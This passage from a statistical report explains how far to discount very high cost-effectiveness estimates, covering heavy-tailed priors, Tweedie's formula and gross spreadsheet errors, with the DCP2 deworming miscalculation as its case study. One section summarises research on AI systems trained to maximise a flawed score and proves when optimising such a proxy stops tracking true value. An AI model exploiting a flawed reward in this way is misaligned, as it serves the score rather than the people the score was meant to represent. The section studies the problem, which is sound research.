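| Log10 SD of speculative errors 1 | 7.2 | 4.3 |

Small changes in the inputs can reverse the ranking. The two projects tie if the standard deviation of the true values is 0.53 instead of 0.5, or if the typical speculative error is a factor of 5.1 instead of 5.6, and no planner will know these figures so precisely. But a small mistake about them does little harm, because the two projects are then almost equally good. If the standard deviation were really 0.55, choosing the well-studied project would lose about 8% of the available benefit. The case for a large discount is much less sensitive to these figures, since the speculative project is worth far less than 100 in every row.

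Ben-Haim objects that the planner has to get these distributions from somewhere, and offers a method that needs no prior. The planner sets a minimum acceptable value and chooses the option that would still meet it after the largest error, measured relative to that option's usual error. Applied to the logarithms with a minimum of 6, this method leads the planner to choose the speculative project, whose estimate is 1.6 error standard deviations above the minimum, compared with 0.9 for the well-studied project. But because the method leaves out the prior, it ignores how rare projects worth 100 are. Under the planner's prior, the speculative project has a 35% chance of being worth at least 6, compared with 54% for the well-studied one.

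Planners can also estimate the prior from past results, as Mudd and colleagues did. In their simulations, when its prior was right, the normal rule had no bias after selection, no matter how strict the threshold was. The rule did worse than no adjustment when the true effects had much heavier tails than the prior.

Mudd and colleagues then took 167 experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples, and used the repeat results in place of the true effects. Compared with the raw results, shrinking every experiment with one normal prior reduced the average error by 12%, and a modified version reduced it by 21%. The modified version widens the prior for experiments with large estimates, so it hardly shrinks the most extreme ones. They attribute the difference to heavy tails, which made the single normal prior shrink the real winners too far.

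## Whether the true values or the errors have the heavier tail

The normal rule gives every estimate the same weight, however extreme, but with other distributions the weight changes as the estimate rises. How far to discount a very high estimate depends mainly on whether extreme true values or extreme errors are more common, and on whether errors add to the true value or multiply it.

### Tweedie's formula

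Suppose errors add to the true value and are normal with standard deviation σ, while true values can have any distribution. Let f(V) be the density of the estimates, meaning how common estimates near V are among comparable projects. Then

adjusted value = V + σ² × (slope of ln f at V).

This is Tweedie's formula. Bradley Efron's *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) traces it to a 1956 paper by Herbert Robbins and examines how well it corrects for selection. To derive it, we write f(V) as a sum, over all possible true values μ, of the prior density of μ times the normal density of the error V − μ. As V rises, each term changes at a proportional rate of (μ − V)/σ². The slope of ln f is the proportional rate of change of f, which equals the average of these rates over the posterior, or (adjusted value − V)/σ². Solving for the adjusted value gives the formula.

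High estimates are usually rarer than slightly lower ones, so the slope is negative and the formula lowers the estimate. More projects lie just below V than just above it, so errors have pushed more projects up to V than down to it. With a normal prior, the slope is −(V − m)/(τ² + σ²), and the formula becomes the weighted average of the prior mean and the estimate.

The prior does not appear in the formula, so a planner with many past estimates could measure f directly. Geneticists do this when they test huge numbers of genetic variants for links to a disease. According to *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse*, they sort the test results into bins of equal width and estimate the density and its slope from the bins. A planner has far fewer estimates, and the fewest at the extremes, where the slope matters most, so it has to assume a shape for the tail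 there.

### When only one of them has a heavy tail

Suppose the true values are centered on 0 and have a power-law tail with index 1.5, so their density falls as V^−2.5, and the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1. Far from the center, normal errors barely change the shape of a power law, so the density of estimates falls at the same rate. The slope of its logarithm is −2.5/V, so the adjusted value is approximately V − 2.5/V. An estimate of 10 has an adjusted value of about 9.75, and an estimate of 100 has one of about 99.975. If the true values were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the adjusted values would be 5 and 50.

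The difference comes from how quickly high estimates become rare. Between 9.5 and 10.5, the density of estimates falls by 22% under the power law and by a factor of about 150 under the normal prior. In the power-law case, projects worth 9 are only slightly more common than projects worth 10, so a project estimated at 10 is about as likely to be worth 11 as 9.

Cook (2010), in *Asymptotic results for Normal-Cauchy model*, proved a result of this kind for true values with a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose tail is a power law with index 1. The gap between the estimate and the adjusted value shrinks toward zero like 1/V, whereas with a normal prior it grows in proportion to V.

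If the two distributions are swapped, true values are normal and errors have the power-law tail. The same arithmetic applies with the roles reversed, because the estimate is the sum of the true value and the error. An estimate of 10 now implies an expected error of about 9.75 and an adjusted value of about 0.25. For an estimate of 100, the adjusted value is 0.025. The higher the estimate, the closer the project's adjusted value is to that of a project picked at random.

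| True values | Errors | Adjusted value, estimate 10 | Adjusted value, estimate 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, SD 1 | Normal, SD 1 | 5 | 50 |
| Power law, index 1.5 | Normal, SD 1 | 9.75 | 99.975 |
| Normal, SD 1 | Power law, index 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| Power law, index 1.5 | The same power law | 5 | 50 |

Dawid (1973), in *Posterior expectations for large observations*, derived tail conditions under which a sufficiently extreme observation leaves the prior unchanged, and others under which the prior stops mattering. O'Hagan (1979), in *On outlier rejection phenomena in Bayes inference*, considered several observations of one quantity. A single observation eventually loses its influence on the posterior as it moves away from the others if the errors have power-law tails, but not if they are normal. For example, a planner with a very wide prior and three equally reliable estimates of 9,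 11 and 1,000 would settle near 10 if the errors were heavy-tailed, but would take the average, 340, if they were normal.

O'Hagan and Pericchi's *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* reviews the later proofs that, in heavy-tailed models, Bayes's rule discards one of two sources of information when they conflict badly enough. O'Hagan and Pericchi also note that the proofs do not come close to covering models as complex as those statisticians use in practice. A cost-effectiveness model with dozens of linked inputs is that complex, so the proofs can suggest how it will behave but cannot guarantee it.

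### When both have power-law tails

The last row of the table has the same adjusted values as the first because true values and errors that are independent and have the same distribution each account for half of the estimate on average. But individual projects are spread very differently around that average. With two normal distributions, a project estimated at 10 is probably worth between 4.3 and 5.7. With two power laws, a project estimated at 100 is probably worth either nearly 100 or very little, and rarely about 50.

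When the true value and the error are both heavy-tailed, a large sum usually comes from just one of them being very large, whereas with normal quantities it usually comes from both being moderately large. Suppose the true value and the error are independent and each exceeds x with probability x^−1.5. The chance that both exceed 50 is 50^−3, or 1 in 125,000. The chance that at least one exceeds 100 is about 1 in 500, which is 250 times as high. For two independent normal quantities with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, both exceeding 5 is about five billion times more likely than at least one exceeding 10.

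With power laws, then, a single large term usually explains a very high estimate, and the planner has to work out whether that term is the true value or the error. Write g(V) for the density of true values at V and h(V) for the density of errors there. The chance that the true value is the large term is approximately

g(V) / (g(V) + h(V)).

The next table applies this to four pairs of tail indices, again assuming that each quantity exceeds x with probability x to the power of minus its index. Multiplying the chance by the estimate gives the part of the adjusted value that comes from possible large true values. The rest comes from ordinary projects and is small.

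| Index of true values | Index of errors | Chance the value is large, estimate 100 | Contribution | Chance, estimate 1,000 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 88% | 88 | 96% | 960 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% | 50 | 50% | 500 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 12% | 12 | 4% | 40 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.2% | 0.2 | 0.006% | 0.06 |

Even if errors have the heavier tail, a higher estimate can still mean a better project. When the tail index is 2 for true values and 1.5 for errors, raising the estimate from 100 to 1,000 cuts the chance of a large true value to about a third of what it was. But that large value is ten times as high, so its contribution to the expected true value more than triples. The contribution shrinks only if the true values' index exceeds the errors' index by more than 1.

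### Two theorems about very high estimates

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved general versions of these results in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They study AI systems trained to maximize a flawed score, and the title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the relevant model, someone picks at random among all the options that score above a threshold t, and t then rises without limit. In this report's notation, the score is the estimate V = μ + X, where μ is the true value and X is the error. Both theorems assume that μ and X are independent.

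Their Theorem 5 gives conditions under which selection achieves nothing in the limit:

- The true values have a finite mean.
- The errors are *subexponential*. This means that for two independent errors X₁ and X₂, the ratio of P(X₁ + X₂ > x) to P(X > x) tends to 2 as x grows, so a large sum almost always comes from one large error. Power laws and log-normals both qualify.
- The true values have a sufficiently lighter tail. For some p > 1, t^p × P(μ > t)/P(X > t) tends to zero.

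The expected true value of the selected option then tends to the prior mean, so in the limit the planner does no better on average than by choosing at random. If the true values and the errors both follow power laws, the last condition holds exactly when the true values' index exceeds the errors' index by more than 1, as in the bottom row of the table above.

The proof divides the projects whose estimates exceed the threshold t by their true value. Most have ordinary true values. An ordinary project needs an error of about t to qualify, and a slightly better project needs a slightly smaller one. But the tail of the errors is so flat near t that the two errors are almost equally likely, so the better project is barely more likely to qualify. Projects with a true value near t are too rare to affect the average. Projects that combine a fairly high value with a fairly large error are also too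 rare, because one large term is much more likely than two medium ones.

Theorem 6 covers light-tailed errors. If the error X satisfies P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) → 0 as t grows, and the true values have a finite mean and no upper limit, then the expected true value of the selected option grows without limit as the selection threshold rises. Normal errors satisfy this condition, but exponential errors do not, because their ratio is constant. The proof uses the fact that, for any value c, options worth more than c + 1 can reach the threshold with an error at least one unit smaller than options worth less than c need. As the threshold rises, the larger error becomes ever less likely relative to the smaller one, so the share of selected options worth less than c tends to zero.

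The expected true value can grow without limit as the estimate rises and still grow very slowly. If true values are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and errors are normal with a standard deviation of 10, Theorem 6 applies, but a plan estimated at 100 has an expected true value of only about 1.

Neither theorem specifies how high an estimate must be before the limit is a good approximation. Kwa and colleagues tested this by drawing up to 65,536 options and picking the one with the highest estimate, with 100 trials at each number of options. The true values had a standard deviation of 2 and the errors had a standard deviation of 1, except in one set of tests with Lévy errors, whose tail is so heavy that their variance is infinite. With normal errors, the chosen option's true value kept rising as the number of options grew. In five of the six combinations of distributions with log-normal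 or Student's t errors, it rose at first and then began to fall at around 100 to 1,000 options. In the sixth, it peaked much later. With Lévy errors, selection barely helped.

A few hundred options is a realistic number for a planner. The errors in these tests were also typically only half as large as the differences between options, so the scores would have looked quite accurate in a check on ordinary options.

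### If errors depend on the true value

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence often fails in practice, and their example shows that light-tailed errors are not enough without it. True values are normal with a standard deviation of 1. Projects worth between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other projects have no error. The errors average zero at every true value and are never heavy-tailed. But an estimate of 20 almost certainly belongs to a project worth between −1 and 1, because an error of ten standard deviations is far more likely than a true value twenty standard deviations above the mean.

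In this example, the adjusted value therefore never exceeds 1 for very high estimates. The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is 1, because projects worth nearly 1 need the smallest errors to reach a given estimate. With either limit, no estimate can identify an excellent project, even though every excellent project gets a perfectly accurate estimate.

Dependence can also help the planner. If larger true values come with proportionally larger errors, as they do when errors multiply the true value, the most extreme estimates tend to belong to good projects, because the errors on bad ones are too small to produce such estimates. With multiplicative errors, the gap between the estimate and the true value depends on the true value, so the two theorems do not apply to it directly, but they do apply after taking logarithms.

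### Errors that multiply the true value

The planner's errors are log-normal. Let s be the standard deviation of their natural logarithms, which is 2.303 times the standard deviation of their log10 values. Suppose the true values μ have a power-law tail with index α. The density of ln μ then falls as e^(−α ln μ), so the logarithm of that density is a straight line in ln μ with slope −α. Adding normal errors to ln μ leaves the slope unchanged, so Tweedie's formula subtracts the same amount, αs², from the logarithm of every high estimate.

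The posterior for ln μ is normal with standard deviation s, so the median true value is V × e^(−αs²) and the mean is e^(s²/2) times the median. The discount is therefore

V / adjusted value = exp((α − ½)s²).

The right-hand side does not contain V, so the discount is the same whether the estimate is 100 or 1,000. With a tail index of 1.5 and a log10 error standard deviation of 0.5, s is 1.15 and the discount is about 3.8. Like the planner's example, the formula assumes that the logarithms of the estimates are unbiased. If the raw estimates are unbiased instead, the planner has already removed some of the excess, and the discount is exp((α − 1)s²), or about 1.9.

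When errors are multiplicative, a high estimate still needs to be discounted even if the true values are very heavy-tailed, because the error is as large in proportion to an estimate of 1,000 as to an estimate of 10. With additive errors of fixed size, the higher estimate is proportionally much more precise, so the discount shrinks toward zero as estimates grow.

With a log-normal prior, the discount keeps growing. The table compares the planner's log-normal prior with a power law that has the same median of 1 and a tail index of 1.5. Speculative projects have an error spread of 0.75.

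| Estimate | Log-normal prior, error SD 0.5 | Power-law prior, error SD 0.5 | Log-normal prior, error SD 0.75 | Power-law prior, error SD 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 3.8 | 15 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 23 | 3.8 | 75 | 19 |
| 10,000 | 72 | 3.8 | 370 | 20 |

The log-normal is like a power law whose index rises with the value. For the planner's prior, this local index is about 1.7 at a true value of 10, 3.5 at 100 and 5.2 at 1,000, so the number of projects that good falls more steeply as the estimate rises. The power law's discount is lower at 10 than at 1,000 only because a power law needs a minimum value. Here the minimum is 0.63, which rules out some of the worst overestimates.

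Switching from the log-normal prior to the power law reverses the planner's choice between its two leading projects. The well-studied project estimated at 10 is still worth 7.2, but the speculative project estimated at 100 is now worth 7.8 instead of 6.5. The results are similar because the two priors differ little at the values these projects probably have. The difference is much larger for a speculative estimate of 1,000, which is worth 13 under the log-normal prior and 53 under the power law.

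The constant discount is also very sensitive to the tail index when errors are large. For speculative projects, it is about 4.4 with an index of 1, 20 with an index of 1.5, and 88 with an index of 2. A planner who knows only that true values are heavy-tailed therefore has little idea how far to discount.

Multiplicative errors might themselves have a power-law tail. With the planner's log-normal prior and errors whose tail index is 1.5, the adjusted value levels off at about 14, however high the estimate. With additive errors, it would fall back to the prior mean of 1.9. An estimate of 10,000 requires an error factor of 10,000 if the project is worth 1, but only 1,000 if it is worth 10, and the smaller factor is about 32 times as likely. A very high estimate is therefore still evidence that the project is better than average.

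### The exchange over fat-tailed quality

Commenters on Eric Neyman's 2023 essay *How much do you believe your results?* debated whether real errors are closer to the additive or the multiplicative kind. Neyman imagines a government program that runs trials of 2,000 health interventions, whose true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The errors have a standard deviation of 1 in half the trials and 3 in the other half, and the reader of the results does not know which trials are which. The adjusted quality rises to 0.64 for a measured result of about 2.6, falls to 0.52 at about 4.5, and then rises again, reaching 1.0 at a result of 10.

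Neyman then makes the size of the error more uncertain by drawing each trial's error standard deviation from a log-normal distribution. Most are between 1 and 3, but there is no upper limit. The expected quality now peaks at 0.57, for a result of about 2.8, and is lower for any higher result. Each trial's error is normal once its standard deviation is known, but a few trials have very large standard deviations, so the errors as a group are heavy-tailed. The true qualities are normal, so the expected quality eventually falls back toward the prior mean as results get higher.

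Karthik Tadepalli objected that these results depend on true quality being about as spread out as the errors. If quality is fat-tailed, Tadepalli argued, the best intervention might be 10 standard deviations better than the mean, and a normal error would hardly affect its estimate. The errors should be normal by the central limit theorem, since a trial averages over many participants, and they shrink as the trial gets larger. Tadepalli also saw no reason to think the noisiest interventions are orders of magnitude noisier than average, whereas the best are orders of magnitude better than average.

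Neyman replied that the reader of a trial does not know the standard deviation of its error. A reader can estimate it well for a clean experiment on a representative sample, but Neyman thought such experiments are rare in practice. The error might also grow in proportion to the effect, and then a power law for effects would imply a power law for the size of the errors. Joshua Blake asked what would happen if the noise were on a log scale. Tadepalli answered that the central limit theorem rules this out, and that nobody measures effects that way.

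Tadepalli is right about sampling error in a single large trial. This is the case of power-law values and normal additive errors, where an estimate of 10 should be adjusted to 9.75. But a planner estimates benefit per dollar by multiplying the trial's result by other uncertain inputs. This makes the estimate's errors roughly log-normal, so the planner is in the situation Blake asked about. A larger trial would measure the effect more precisely but would not reduce the uncertainty in the other inputs.

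How much this matters depends on the size of the remaining error. With power-law values of index 1.5, the constant discount is only 1.4 for well-studied projects, so Tadepalli's conclusion is roughly correct for them. For speculative projects the discount approaches 20.

In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *How much do you believe your results?*, Jan Christian Refsgaard offered some evidence for fat tails, reporting that a Cauchy distribution fits more than 20,000 effects from the Cochrane database of medical trials very well once each is divided by its standard error. On this view, one should shrink an effect of two standard errors heavily and a very large effect hardly at all. Dividing by the standard error removes the sampling noise from the comparison but doesn't address mistakes that the standard error leaves out.

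Fabien Roger tried several distributions in a short simulation, also in the LessWrong comments. The top studies could be trusted if the true values were larger or had a fatter tail than the errors, but not if the reverse held. When both had the same distribution, the true value averaged half the measured one. Roger concluded that if errors are smaller than the real differences, even by only a factor of 2, one can probably trust the results without correction, whatever the shape of the distributions. The tests by Kwa and colleagues contradict this if "smaller" refers to the standard deviation. The errors in those tests had half the standard deviation of the true values, yet strong selection still backfired when the errors had the heavier tail. It is safer to compare the tails, which Roger also recommended.

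In a later review of the essay, Neyman raised a different doubt about applying it to speculative projects. Neyman suggested that estimates for these projects are mostly partial, not noisy. Suppose a planner measures a project's direct effects exactly and knows nothing about its indirect effects except that they average zero. The estimate may be far from the truth, but it is still the best guess, so the planner should not discount it. Neyman's example is a $5,000 donation that saves a child's life. The estimate leaves out the farm animals the child will eventually eat and the child's small influence on the long-run future. For this reason, Neyman thought the best-looking speculative projects were still better than well-evidenced ones, but had not thought the argument through and expected good counterarguments.

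In principle, we can tell the two kinds of estimate apart by their spread, because noise makes estimates more spread out than the true values, while leaving effects out makes them less spread out. The planner's speculative estimates have a log10 standard deviation of 0.90, compared with 0.5 for the true values, so they are noisy by assumption. Real speculative estimates probably mix the two, since an analyst who cannot measure an input will leave out some effects and guess at others. Neyman's argument applies to the omissions, but a guessed input that multiplies the rest of the calculation still adds noise.

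## How gross errors produce extreme estimates

The planner's log-normal errors come from many modest uncertainties multiplied together. Other errors come from mistakes such as misreading a table or misplacing a decimal point. A *gross error* is a mistake that leaves an estimate nearly uninformative about the true value. Even rare gross errors can account for most of the very high estimates a planner sees.

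### Five mistakes in one spreadsheet

In 2006 the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (DCP2) put the cost of treating schoolchildren for intestinal worms at $3.41 per DALY averted. Only hygiene promotion cost less per DALY in the report. The World Bank and the WHO were among the report's four sponsors, the Gates Foundation paid for most of it, and the chapter on worms had 18 authors.

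GiveWell doubted the figure, partly because a study in Kenya had put the cost of treating the same infections at $280 per DALY. After months of correspondence with six scholars, it obtained the spreadsheet behind the estimate. GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming*, published in 2011, describes five errors. Nearly all the benefit in the spreadsheet came from curing a single symptom, cognitive impairment caused by roundworm, and three of the errors exaggerated it:

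- The source table gave the number of children at risk of the impairment, and the spreadsheet's author took them all to have it. Only about 5% of them do, so this overstated the number of cases 20 times.
- The author took a figure that applied to a million children and used it for a group of 208,530, which overstated the number of cases by a further factor of about 5.
- The disability weight, which runs from 0 for full health to 1 for death, was 0.463 when it should have been 0.024. The official tables had swapped the weights of two roundworm symptoms, and the author copied the wrong one.

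Together these mistakes overstated the burden of this one symptom by a factor of 20 × 4.8 × 19.3, or about 1,850. The cost per DALY changed by much less, because the other symptoms made up most of the benefit after the correction. The last two errors, both for whipworm, were another pair of swapped weights and a symptom duration of 0.05 years instead of a full year.

The next table shows how the figure changed with successive corrections. One intermediate result comes from GiveWell's *Some considerations against more investment in cost-effectiveness estimates*. The last row is a separate estimate by Sinick (2011), a GiveWell volunteer, in *Cost-Effectiveness in $/DALY for Deworming Interventions*.

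| Version of the calculation | Cost per DALY |
|---|---|
| As published | $3.41 |
| Roundworm disability weight corrected | $23.92 |
| All three roundworm errors corrected | $515 |
| All five errors corrected | $326.43 |
| Lasting effects of infection also counted | $138.28 |
| Sinick's separate estimate | $82.54 |

Correcting the whipworm errors made deworming look better, but the errors that had made it look too good were larger.

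The corrected figure of $326.43 per DALY is 96 times the published one, but GiveWell considered the corrected calculation too harsh. Its own best guess was $30 to $80 per DALY, which would make the published figure 9 to 23 times too low. The DCP2 calculation had ignored the lasting effects of infection, and it assumed a cost of $0.225 per child treated where Sinick used $0.085. A later estimate also falls between the two DCP2 figures. *An Investment Case for Ending Neglected Tropical Diseases* (2017), a chapter in the report's third edition, cites $118 per DALY for treating schoolchildren in Côte d'Ivoire for intestinal worms and schistosomiasis together. None of these figures includes deworming's possible effect on adult incomes, which became the main argument for deworming and the subject of a separate dispute.

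The same chapter also gave the cost of treating schistosomiasis, another worm infection, as $3.36 to $6.92 per DALY, when the correct range was $336 to $692. The correct figures appeared elsewhere in the same report. The chapter put the cost of treating both kinds of infection together at $8 to $19, more than the stated cost of treating either one alone. In its 2010 post *Cost-effectiveness estimates*, GiveWell noticed that these numbers did not fit the surrounding sentences, guessed that someone had switched two of them, and thought the figure might be off by a factor of 2 to 5. Will Crouch then reported in the comments that the World Bank had confirmed a stray decimal point. The inconsistency was easy to see, but it did not reveal that the error was a factor of 100.

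### Checking an estimate against a known total

GiveWell found the roundworm errors by asking what the spreadsheet implied about the world. According to its figures, 22% of Latin American children aged 5 to 14 had cognitive impairment from roundworm, with a disability weight not far below that of blindness, which was 0.6. There were about 110 million children of that age in the region, so the implied burden was

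22% × 110 million × 0.463 = 11.2 million DALYs a year.

The official burden of roundworm, counting every symptom, was 31,000 DALYs in these children and 915,000 worldwide. The spreadsheet implied a burden about 360 times the official total for the region. With the corrected figures, the same calculation gives 0.23% × 110 million × 0.024, or about 6,000 DALYs, which is well within that total.

A planner can run the same check on any estimate that starts from the size of a problem, by scaling the implied problem up to a whole population and comparing the result with a total that someone else compiled. This takes a few minutes and does not require knowing where a mistake might be. But it tests only the part of the calculation that describes the problem, so it would miss a wrong drug price, or a decimal point misplaced in copying out the final answer, as happened with schistosomiasis.

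The total also has to be independent of the estimate. Here it nearly wasn't, because the wrong disability weight came from the official tables. Colin Mathers, who co-wrote those tables, told GiveWell that his team had noticed the swap and corrected it in the WHO's calculations, though perhaps not in every published table. If the official total had used the wrong weight too, the discrepancy would have been smaller and easier to dismiss.

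Nobody seems to have made this comparison between 2006 and 2011, although an article in *The Lancet* and several charity evaluators, including GiveWell, cited the figure. GiveWell suggested that few people can judge a cost per DALY by intuition. It also suggested that the worm experts who could have spotted the problem might have lacked the time, or the familiarity with DALYs and Excel, to work through the spreadsheet. GiveWell added that in most fields a wrong figure eventually produces a strange result that someone notices, but in aid people can go on using one indefinitely.

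### How often estimates contain large mistakes

Small mistakes are nearly universal in spreadsheets. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) averaged 14 laboratory studies and found that people building spreadsheets got 3.9% of cells wrong. Intensive inspections of 85 spreadsheets in real use found errors in 94% of them. *Assessment of technical errors and validation processes in economic models* (Radeva, Hopkin and colleagues, 2020) reviewed all 41 cost-effectiveness models in the drug appraisals that England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence completed in 2017. Only two had no reported errors, although the drug companies had validated every model in some way.

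Most of these mistakes were probably minor. In eight of the 41 appraisals (20%), the errors were notable enough to appear in the final document, and all eight drugs still received a positive recommendation. *Analysis of health economics assessment reports for pharmaceuticals in France* found that official reviewers had reported programming errors in three of 19 models. These counts do not show how many estimates are wrong by a factor of 100, but the share is presumably well below 20% for models that companies expect a regulator to examine.

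In a comment on GiveWell's post about the DCP2 errors, Nick Beckstead gave a 10% chance that simple computational errors had thrown off another highly rated DCP2 estimate by a factor of 100, and a 30% chance that they had thrown one off by a factor of 10. Before the errors were discovered, he might have said 3% and 10%. GiveWell replied that errors of this size could by themselves account for the whole spread of DCP2's estimates, about 69% of which were within a factor of 10 of the average. It also argued that the deworming estimate had been unusually likely to be wrong because it was so extreme.

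### A 5% chance of a gross error

Suppose that 5% of the planner's well-studied estimates contain a gross error. Gross errors have a log10 standard deviation of 2, so these estimates are typically wrong by a factor of 100, about the size of the two DCP2 mistakes. They are as likely to be too low as too high. The other 95% have the usual error standard deviation of 0.25. The planner cannot tell which estimates contain gross errors.

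Astronomers have used this kind of model to combine measurements that contradict one another. Press (1996), in *Understanding Data Better with Bayesian and Global Statistical Methods*, applied it to the Hubble constant, which describes how fast the universe is expanding. The model gives each measurement some probability of being bad and uses the data to help identify which ones are. *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (2022) notes that the model keeps a measurement with an unrealistically small stated error from outweighing several others that agree, and that Press's answer has since proved accurate. The planner has only one estimate per project, so it has to use its prior, rather than other measurements, to judge whether that estimate is bad.

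The true values have a log10 variance of 0.25. The logarithms of sound estimates therefore have a standard deviation of √(0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.56, and those of broken estimates have one of √(0.25 + 4) = 2.06. Write f and g for the two normal densities, both centered on 0. For an estimate whose base-10 logarithm is x, Bayes's rule gives

chance that it is broken = 0.05 g(x) / (0.05 g(x) + 0.95 f(x)).

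The adjusted value is then an average of what the project would be worth in each case, weighted by this chance. The shrinkage factor is 0.80 if the estimate is sound and 0.25/4.25, or about 0.06, if it is broken. The first two rows of the table show the number of estimates within about 12% of the figure at the top of the column.

| Step | Estimate 10 | Estimate 100 | Estimate 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
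| Sound estimates, per million projects | 13,700 | 114 | 0.04 |
| Broken estimates, per million projects | 860 | 604 | 336 |
| Chance that the estimate is broken | 6% | 84% | 99.99% |
| Value if sound | 7.2 | 45 | 287 |
| Value if broken | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Adjusted value | 6.9 | 9.2 | 2.8 |

For an estimate of 100, the last step is 0.16 × 45 + 0.84 × 2.4 = 9.2. Sound estimates are 120 times rarer at 100 than at 10, because few projects are that good, but broken ones are only 1.4 times rarer, because a typical gross error can easily raise an ordinary project's estimate to either figure. The possibility of a gross error hardly affects the discount at 10, but raises it from 2.2 to 11 at 100, and from 3.5 to about 350 at 1,000.

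The adjusted value peaks at about 14, for an estimate of 43. It then falls as the estimate rises, and a well-studied project estimated at more than about 130 is worth less than one estimated at 10. Karnofsky drew a curve of similar shape from different assumptions. The decline stops at an estimate of about 800, after which the adjusted value rises slowly because even an estimate with a gross error gets a little weight. It reaches only 4.2 for an estimate of a million.

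Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) made a parallel argument about very small probabilities in *Probing the Improbable*. A calculation that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion is reliable only if the argument behind it is sound. If a flaw in the argument is far more likely than that, the calculation provides little information about the real risk. Similarly, one in a billion of the planner's projects is truly worth 1,000 or more, while about one estimate in 275 reaches 1,000 because of a gross error.

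Gross errors make less difference to speculative estimates, which were already heavily discounted. If 5% of speculative estimates also contain gross errors, the adjusted value of the speculative project estimated at 100 falls from 6.5 to 5.9, and the well-studied project estimated at 10 is still slightly ahead at 6.9. A higher speculative estimate would barely help, because the largest adjusted value for any estimate below a billion is 7.1, at an estimate of about 380.

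### What moves the turning point

The 5% and the standard deviation of 2 are both guesses, so the next table varies them for well-studied projects.

| Share of gross errors | Their log10 SD | Estimate at the turning point | Adjusted value there | Adjusted value at 100 | Adjusted value at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 170 | 49 | 41 | 4.5 |
| 1% | 2 | 78 | 25 | 24 | 3.0 |
| 5% | 2 | 43 | 14 | 9.2 | 2.8 |
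| 20% | 2 | 24 | 8.0 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| 5% | 1 | 57 | 16 | 14 | 7.0 |
| 5% | 3 | 45 | 15 | 9.8 | 2.3 |

The share of gross errors matters more than their size, but cutting the share from 5% to 1% moves the turning point only from 43 to 78. Sound estimates become about four times rarer over that range, which offsets most of the fivefold drop in gross errors. An estimate of 1,000 is nearly worthless in every row with a standard deviation of 2, even when only one estimate in a thousand is a gross error. If gross errors are typically a factor of 10 instead of 100, fewer of them reach 1,000, and those that do are more likely to belong to good projects.

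The results depend much more on the prior. Under the power law with a tail index of 1.5, sound estimates of 100 and 1,000 are less rare, and the adjusted values are about 21 and 18 instead of 9.2 and 2.8. The estimate of 1,000 is still 98% likely to be broken, but the project would be worth about 700 if the estimate were sound, and the 2% chance that it is sound contributes 15 to the adjusted value. A planner who believes in a power law should therefore check an estimate of 1,000 carefully before discarding it.

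### What checking does to the error rate

Inspection lowers the share of broken estimates, but by less than most people expect. In nine experiments that Panko summarizes, people inspecting spreadsheets found an average of 60% of the errors. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) reports that groups find about 80% when they inspect cell by cell, but describes this process as exhausting and expensive. If inspectors found and repaired gross errors at these rates, one inspector would cut the planner's share of broken estimates from 5% to 2%, and a group would cut it to 1%. The adjusted value of a well-studied estimate of 100 would rise from 9.2 to 16 with one inspector or 24 with a group, compared with 45 if there were no gross errors.

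A second inspector would help less than the first, because some errors are hard for everyone to see. In one experiment with 14 errors, each of the seven hardest was found by fewer than 40% of the experienced developers who took part, and each of the hardest three by fewer than 10%. Omissions are especially easy to miss, since there is no wrong cell to look at. GiveWell missed one of the five DCP2 errors at first, and made substantial mistakes when it tried to add the lasting effects of infection. More than a year later, a supporter, David Barry, went through GiveWell's deworming spreadsheets. In *Guest post from David Barry about deworming cost-effectiveness*, he reported a formula error that changed the overall result by about 10%, and another mistake in the DCP2 spreadsheet. Both were much smaller than the errors found in the first round of checking, which is encouraging, though this is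 only one case.

These detection rates are for errors of every size. A planner worried about gross errors can look for them more directly by comparing an estimate with a known total, or by having someone rebuild the estimate from the original sources without seeing the first version, as Sinick did. His result was far above the published $3.41, which GiveWell found strange because he had used sources that the chapter's authors suggested. Carl Shulman suggested in a comment to GiveWell that funders pay independent teams to attack published estimates, starting with the top-rated interventions and working down. The model supports that order, because the chance of finding a gross error is 84% for an estimate of 100 and only 6% for an estimate of 10.

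Suppose a check catches nine out of ten broken estimates and never flags a sound one. Before the check, the odds that an estimate of 100 is broken are 5.4 to 1. If the estimate passes, the odds fall to 0.54 to 1, a 35% chance, and the adjusted value rises from 9.2 to 30. For an estimate of 1,000, the odds start at about 8,900 to 1, and passing the same check raises the adjusted value only from 2.8 to 3.1. For that estimate to be as likely sound as broken after it passed, the check would have to miss only one broken estimate in 8,900.

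## The dispute over priors for very large claims

In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued that a rough estimate can deserve less weight the larger it is. He was addressing donors who ranked charities by multiplying their best guesses together and gave to the charity with the highest result. These donors often admitted that their figures were rough, but thought they could use an estimate as it stood if it was as likely to be too low as too high.

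One of Karnofsky's examples was a 2010 argument for a deworming charity by Will Crouch of Giving What We Can, a group that promotes giving to effective charities. Crouch took the DCP2 figure of about $3.40 per DALY and assumed that the charity wasted the 26% of its budget that it did not spend on deworming programs. That raised the cost to $4.60, still lower than DCP2's figures for tuberculosis treatment or bed nets, so Crouch thought donors could support the charity without knowing more about its other work. The allowance for waste changed the estimate by a factor of 1.35, while correcting the mistakes in DCP2's spreadsheet later changed it by a factor of 96.

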